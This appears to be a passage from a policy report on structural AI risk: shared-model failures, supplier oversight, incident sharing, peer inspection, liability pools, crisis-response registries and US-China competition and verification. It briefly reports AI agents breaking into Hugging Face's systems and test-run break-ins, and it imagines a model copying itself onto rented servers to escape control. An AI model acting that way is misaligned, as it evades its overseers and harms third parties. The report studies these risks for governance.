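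In the earlier example, ten hospitals shared one model, and their city had a crisis about once every 100 days. If no more than two hospitals could share a model, the city would need five models. The city can cope with two affected hospitals, so a crisis would require at least two models to fail on the same day. If the models failed independently, this would happen about once every 1,000 days.

Under the limit, some hospitals would have to buy their fourth or fifth choice of model. The limit would also achieve little if models from different companies made the same mistakes, as Google's and Writer's did. The supervisor would therefore need to test how often models fail together and have the power to block a purchase or make it more expensive.

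Britain has begun to supervise suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were the first to come under this oversight, on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The government has since added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic to finance (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*).

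Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. If the government added them, regulators could require them to warn banks before changing or withdrawing a model, keep the old version available for a time, and take part in system-wide tests. These duties would reduce the harm from outages and sudden changes, but they would not affect how hastily a developer had tested the model.

In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thought that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, though it expected the risk to grow, possibly quickly (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026)). By November the committee was more concerned, and wrote in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, and that common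 technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, still does not want to start with regulation. He wrote in September that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come first, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. American stock exchanges already have such a point of intervention, a 15-minute halt in trading when the main share index falls by 7%. For AI agents, it might be a power to disconnect every agent that runs on a faulty model. Bailey's caution makes sense for concentration limits, which could force firms to use worse models for no benefit. It makes less sense for a register of who uses which model, because supervisors cannot understand the system without that information and firms may not volunteer it.

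### Learning from another company's near miss

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators thought the reactor had enough water and cut back the emergency cooling, but they realised what was wrong in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same company had designed both reactors. One of its engineers had urged it to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

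AI developers have also been slow to learn from one another. Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Sharing records is particularly useful for rare failures, which one company may never see. At Anthropic's rate of about one incident in every 47,000 test runs, a company with 10,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one, while ten such companies that pooled their records would have about an 88% chance.

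Current laws require developers to report serious incidents to officials, but other developers also need to learn from those incidents quickly and in a form they can use. Aviation offers one model. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. A similar body for AI could remove names and trade secrets from a report and send a warning to every developer and testing firm.

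The developers would also need a common scale for how serious an incident is, or one company might treat as routine what another considers an emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification, which saves people from having to agree on terms during a crisis. In July, the Bank of England launched a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

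But a developer that shortened its tests would have nothing to report until something went wrong.

### Why peer inspection worked for nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each nuclear plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. It doesn't publish the grades it gives plants, but the utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades at a closed meeting, so a poor grade is embarrassing.

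Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO's exact share of the improvement is unknown.

Only a few dozen companies ran US nuclear plants, and they all expected to suffer if any of them had another meltdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when it set premiums. The regulator could also close plants, and in 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect, but its further criticism after the shutdown helped force out the utility's top executives.

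The leading AI developers are few enough to form a similar body. An accident at one company affects the others less uniformly than it did among the utilities, because it may bring stricter rules for all of them but may also send its customers to the others. No insurer appears to play the role that the utilities' insurer did. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but no American agency can yet stop a dangerous training run.

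INPO also had the advantage that most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a visiting inspector did not work for a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic could take home methods worth billions of dollars. AI developers would therefore need neutral inspectors, such as the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit.

A body like INPO could still supplement embedded evaluators by grading every company on the same scale and showing all the grades to every company's board. In an assurance game, this would give each developer the evidence it needs that the others are taking care, without revealing anyone's training methods. The inspectors could also compare how long each company tested its latest model, to detect rushed testing that incident reports miss. But Peach Bottom suggests that the grades would change little at a stubborn company unless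 an insurer or regulator acted on them.

### Making companies pay for shared harm

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. This works best when victims know which company to sue and the company can afford to pay.

Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, but the company could pay at most $100 billion. A $2 billion safeguard would halve the chance. Society would gain, because the expected harm would fall by $5 billion. The company's expected payments would fall by only $0.5 billion, so it would not buy the safeguard on financial grounds alone.

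Victims may also be unable to tell whose product hurt them. Courts faced this problem with DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women until 1971. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later and could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. In 1980, the Supreme Court of California adopted market-share liability, which allowed a victim to recover damages from each manufacturer she sued in proportion to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer could prove that it had not made the pills.

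Market-share liability could help if, for example, a fraudster had used one of several chatbots and destroyed the evidence of which one. But AI models differ from one another, whereas DES pills were essentially identical. Suppose company A has 60% of the market and company B has 40%, but B's model is ten times as likely to help a fraudster. Under market-share liability, A pays 60% of the damages. If the court adjusted for the difference in safety, A would pay about 13%. Market-share liability would therefore give A little credit for its care, but the fairer, adjusted rule would require a reliable measure of how dangerous each model was.

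Compulsory insurance pools help pay for harm that exceeds one company's assets. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at about that amount, which critics see as a subsidy.

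An AI pool could work the same way. Suppose five developers can each pay $50 billion, and one of them causes $200 billion of damage. Without a pool, the victims recover only a quarter of their losses. A pool would cover the remaining $150 billion by collecting $37.5 billion from each of the other four developers. Each developer would then have a strong reason to care how safely the others work, as INPO's members did. But a careless company might rely on the others to pay, so someone would have to assess the danger each company posed and set higher contributions for the more dangerous ones.

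The pool could not cover a correlated failure. If all five developers caused the same damage in one year, the victims would lose $1 trillion, but the pool would hold only $250 billion.

Insurance makes AI safer only if its price reflects the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) leaves out risk transfer, such as insurance, because it does not itself reduce harm. Insurers would have very little past data on AI catastrophes to set prices with, so they would depend on inspectors to tell a careful company from a careless one.

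None of this addresses every structural cause. If competition leads all developers to shorten their tests, victims can sue the company whose model harmed them, but its rivals don't have to pay damages for adding to the pressure. If people gradually lose influence because firms replace workers with cheaper AI, a court may have no unlawful act to consider.

### Preparing for prevention to fail

Mengesha argues that company frameworks leave a "robustness gap" because they focus on preventing disasters and barely cover how society would respond to one. They assign decisions inside the company but don't set out what cloud providers, hospitals or officials should do. They also sort dangers into separate categories, although a real crisis could span several. For instance, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety controls.

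This preparation is itself a collective action problem. Everyone benefits if society recovers quickly, but the company that pays for spare capacity or agrees to slow down bears most of the burden. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, since a published trigger leaves them less free to react to a competitor. Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold was.

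Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan listing triggers, actions and resources. A public authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to switch them off, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Both companies could follow their plans while the model kept running. The registry would expose this conflict before the emergency, in time to arrange a faster procedure.

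Governments could favour companies with good plans when awarding contracts or access to public computing. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would discourage empty promises, but it could encourage companies to choose triggers that would almost never be met. Mengesha acknowledges other weaknesses, including badly chosen scenarios, plans that exist only on paper and the false confidence they might create.

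A basic version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so it could begin in one country or one sector. It would be most useful in a sudden crisis that people can still contain. It would help much less after a developer had published a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

The tools address different parts of structural risk, and none of them sets a limit on how fast developers may go.

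| Tool | What it reaches | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-wide stress test | Shared failures, and growing dependence if repeated | Haste among developers | A register of who uses which model |
| Concentration limit | Many users relying on one model | Haste, and hidden links between models | Tests of how often models fail together |
| Duties for critical suppliers | Outages and sudden changes | Conflict or collusion among agents | Power to designate AI developers |
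| Incident reporting | Mistakes that other companies could repeat | Haste and dependence that have not yet caused harm | A neutral body and protection for those who report |
| Peer inspection | Tests shortened under competitive pressure | Dependence among users | An insurer or regulator that acts on bad grades |
| Liability and insurance pools | Costs that fall on outsiders | Gradual loss of influence, and losses larger than the pool | A fair way to divide the bill |
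| Response registry | Sudden crises that cross several sectors | Competitive pressure and slow harm | Realistic scenarios and regular drills |

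## Can any of this work if other countries do not take part?

American laws and agreements among American companies do not bind developers in China. Opponents of a slowdown therefore argue that strict rules at home would only change who builds the dangerous systems. They say the United States would give up its lead, and everyone would face much the same risk from Chinese models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's shorter version of this argument, "whoever wins AI wins".

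The strongest form of the objection also undermines the earlier remedies, because a government can fine a company that rushes, but nobody can fine the United States or China. The two governments would have to rely on threats of retaliation, or on inspections that let each confirm the other is taking care.

### How large is the American lead?

Independent estimates of the American lead are similar to Amodei's six to 12 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Epoch uses public release dates, and ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. The AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months in the summer of 2026.

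Chinese companies narrow the gap by learning from American ones. They use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They also adopt methods that American companies have already proven and buy training materials after the price has fallen. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead, though ChinaTalk notes that the evidence for this figure is scarce.

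A country that leads in AI can slow down alone, but doing so uses up its lead, so it can gain only as much time as the lead is long. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and Chinese developers keep moving at the present American pace. If the Americans stop, China catches up after seven months. If they go half as fast, China catches up after 14 months, during which the Americans make the progress that would otherwise have taken seven. Either way, they gain seven extra months for safety work, and the same is true at any reduced speed.

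Chinese developers probably could not keep up that pace without new American models to learn from. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. That would give the United States the lower end of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The group thinks an international agreement could provide years of extra time, potentially decades.

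*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, which it puts at nine times China's. It estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. The American company could therefore use up its lead on safety work and still match its rival's speed with only some of its chips.

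If American companies have nine times China's computing power, as Parrack's figure suggests, even a strict domestic rule might not lose them the race. Under the AI Futures proposal described earlier, they could use only 5% of their computing power to make models more capable, which would equal 45% of China's total. China would use slightly more if it devoted half of its computing power to research. A milder rule that took up 1% of American developers' computing power would reduce the ninefold advantage to about 8.9. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expects the next set of safety rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are, to be about that light.

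These totals don't show how each country divides its chips. If China pooled all of its computing power in one project and four companies split America's equally, each American company would have only 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. The advantage also depends on export controls continuing to work.

Theft could erase the American lead much faster than a slowdown would. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND study, argues that the leading developers are not on track to protect their models from a hostile state. If Chinese spies can copy a model's weights soon after an American company finishes training it, the company gains very little by racing ahead. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI exceeds human ability.

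### Slowing the other side

One strategy is to slow China down. Amodei supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chips are the most obvious target. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power but meaningfully lagged only in the last.

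According to HODL FM, Anthropic has argued that tighter export controls and limits on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would also improve the chances of cooperating with China on safety. If each month of lead gives a month of extra time, a two-year lead would be enough for the slowdown Amodei wants. But Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would hold back.

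The United States tightened its controls on chip exports on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, so the new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China threatened countermeasures. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to make its own chips.

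Developers are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But ChinaTalk points out that a customer can still see what a coding agent does, such as which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese developer can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. The safeguards may therefore be weakest for coding, the skill that does most to speed up AI research.

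### Does slowing China make a deal harder?

The other strategy is an agreement in which both countries slow down. Amodei wants to pursue both at once, coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that a single deal cannot include both. Its main example is an agreement to limit recursive self-improvement in both countries.

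| China's situation | Access to the best chips | May use AI to speed up research |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | Restricted | Yes |
| Deal, export controls kept | Restricted | No |
| Deal, export controls lifted | Equal to America's | No |

Without a deal, China has fewer chips but might find better algorithms that make up for the shortage. If it accepts a deal while the chip controls remain, it gives up that chance and still has fewer chips. LawAI concludes that China would refuse. China would probably put more effort into algorithms instead, and if it feared permanent American military supremacy, it might consider attacking chip factories in Taiwan.

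LawAI therefore proposes a trade in which China accepts limits on recursive self-improvement and the United States gives it equal access to chips. The precedent is the Cold War nuclear treaties, which left the two superpowers with roughly equal numbers of weapons. LawAI admits that China could then catch up or even take the lead, but thinks an agreement probably requires parity.

The argument that China would refuse is a little too strong, because China would also gain from a slower American programme. An AI that escaped human control in California could do damage in Shanghai. In the racing model described earlier, a team that would much rather lose the race than see a disaster has little reason to cut safety. A Chinese government with those preferences might accept second place. But neither government has said anything to suggest that it would accept second place, so LawAI's conclusion is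 probably right in practice.

Export controls can still help bring about a deal. LawAI would keep them until there is one, because lifting them is something the United States can offer. But they become an obstacle once China expects them to stay no matter what it agrees to. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. China could reasonably take this to mean it will always be behind.

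The trade has two practical difficulties. China's small orders for the H200 suggest that it may value access to American chips less each year, although equal access to the best ones would be a much better offer. The United States would also be handing over chips it could not take back, in return for a hard-to-check promise about research. It could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in stages.

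### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

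The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's systems in the same way, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government.

Governments can only share information about AI incidents they know about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says the United States and China would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The United States has no such federal rule. According to LawAI, California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

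Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. By the start of December, there was no public sign that the dialogue planned for November had taken place.

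None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be nearly the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Trump has said that both leaders want regulations, but at the summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

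### What could inspectors check?

An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would have to rest on things that each country can check. The largest data centres are the easiest to check because they use as much electricity as a city, and their power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* therefore proposes that the United States and China limit the electrical capacity of the data centres they add. It calls this limit coarse but predicts that it would cause a significant delay.

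Inspectors can also check chips by sampling. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 1,000 of them. If an inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 95%.

Checking a declared training run is harder but probably possible. The developer could save copies of the model during training. An inspector could then repeat a randomly chosen part of the training and check whether it turns one saved copy into the next. This would not uncover an undeclared run. Such a run might use chips outside the agreement, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute".

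Hidden chips become more useful as algorithms improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years, which would be much easier to hide. Inspectors cannot count the methods themselves, because they are ideas and code.

How a company uses its models internally may be the hardest thing to verify. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop hardware for international inspections, such as taps on a data centre's network, and ways to convert data centres so they can run models but not train them. A tap can help detect training, because chips exchange large amounts of data during training. But a model writing code for its successor can look much like one writing code for a customer. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see what the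 model was working on, and few governments would show that to a rival.

Limits on data centres and chips are easier to verify than the limits Amodei and LawAI most want, which are on recursive self-improvement. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time to convince the other that it had stopped. A collapse of the agreement would then be dangerous, because both countries could suddenly switch all those chips back on.

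### Is the race partly a story?

Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks is for American companies to keep their lead. A lead probably helps, since a better model can find flaws before an attacker does, but it doesn't protect against losing control of the better model.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. A country's power also depends on its factories, energy, engineers and allies. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

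The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's belief in a winner-takes-all contest raises the risk of conflict. This is plausible because a government that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, as in the assurance game. Suspicion can also spread quickly. After Amodei's September essay, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

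American developers benefit from the idea of a race because it gives them a reason not to stop and an argument for restricting foreign competitors. But there is also evidence that the rivalry is real. Anthropic says that Alibaba made 151 million exchanges with its models in one distillation campaign, which, if accurate, is a serious effort to catch up. A fairer test of a company's motives would be whether it supported a verified slowdown that left China equal to the United States.
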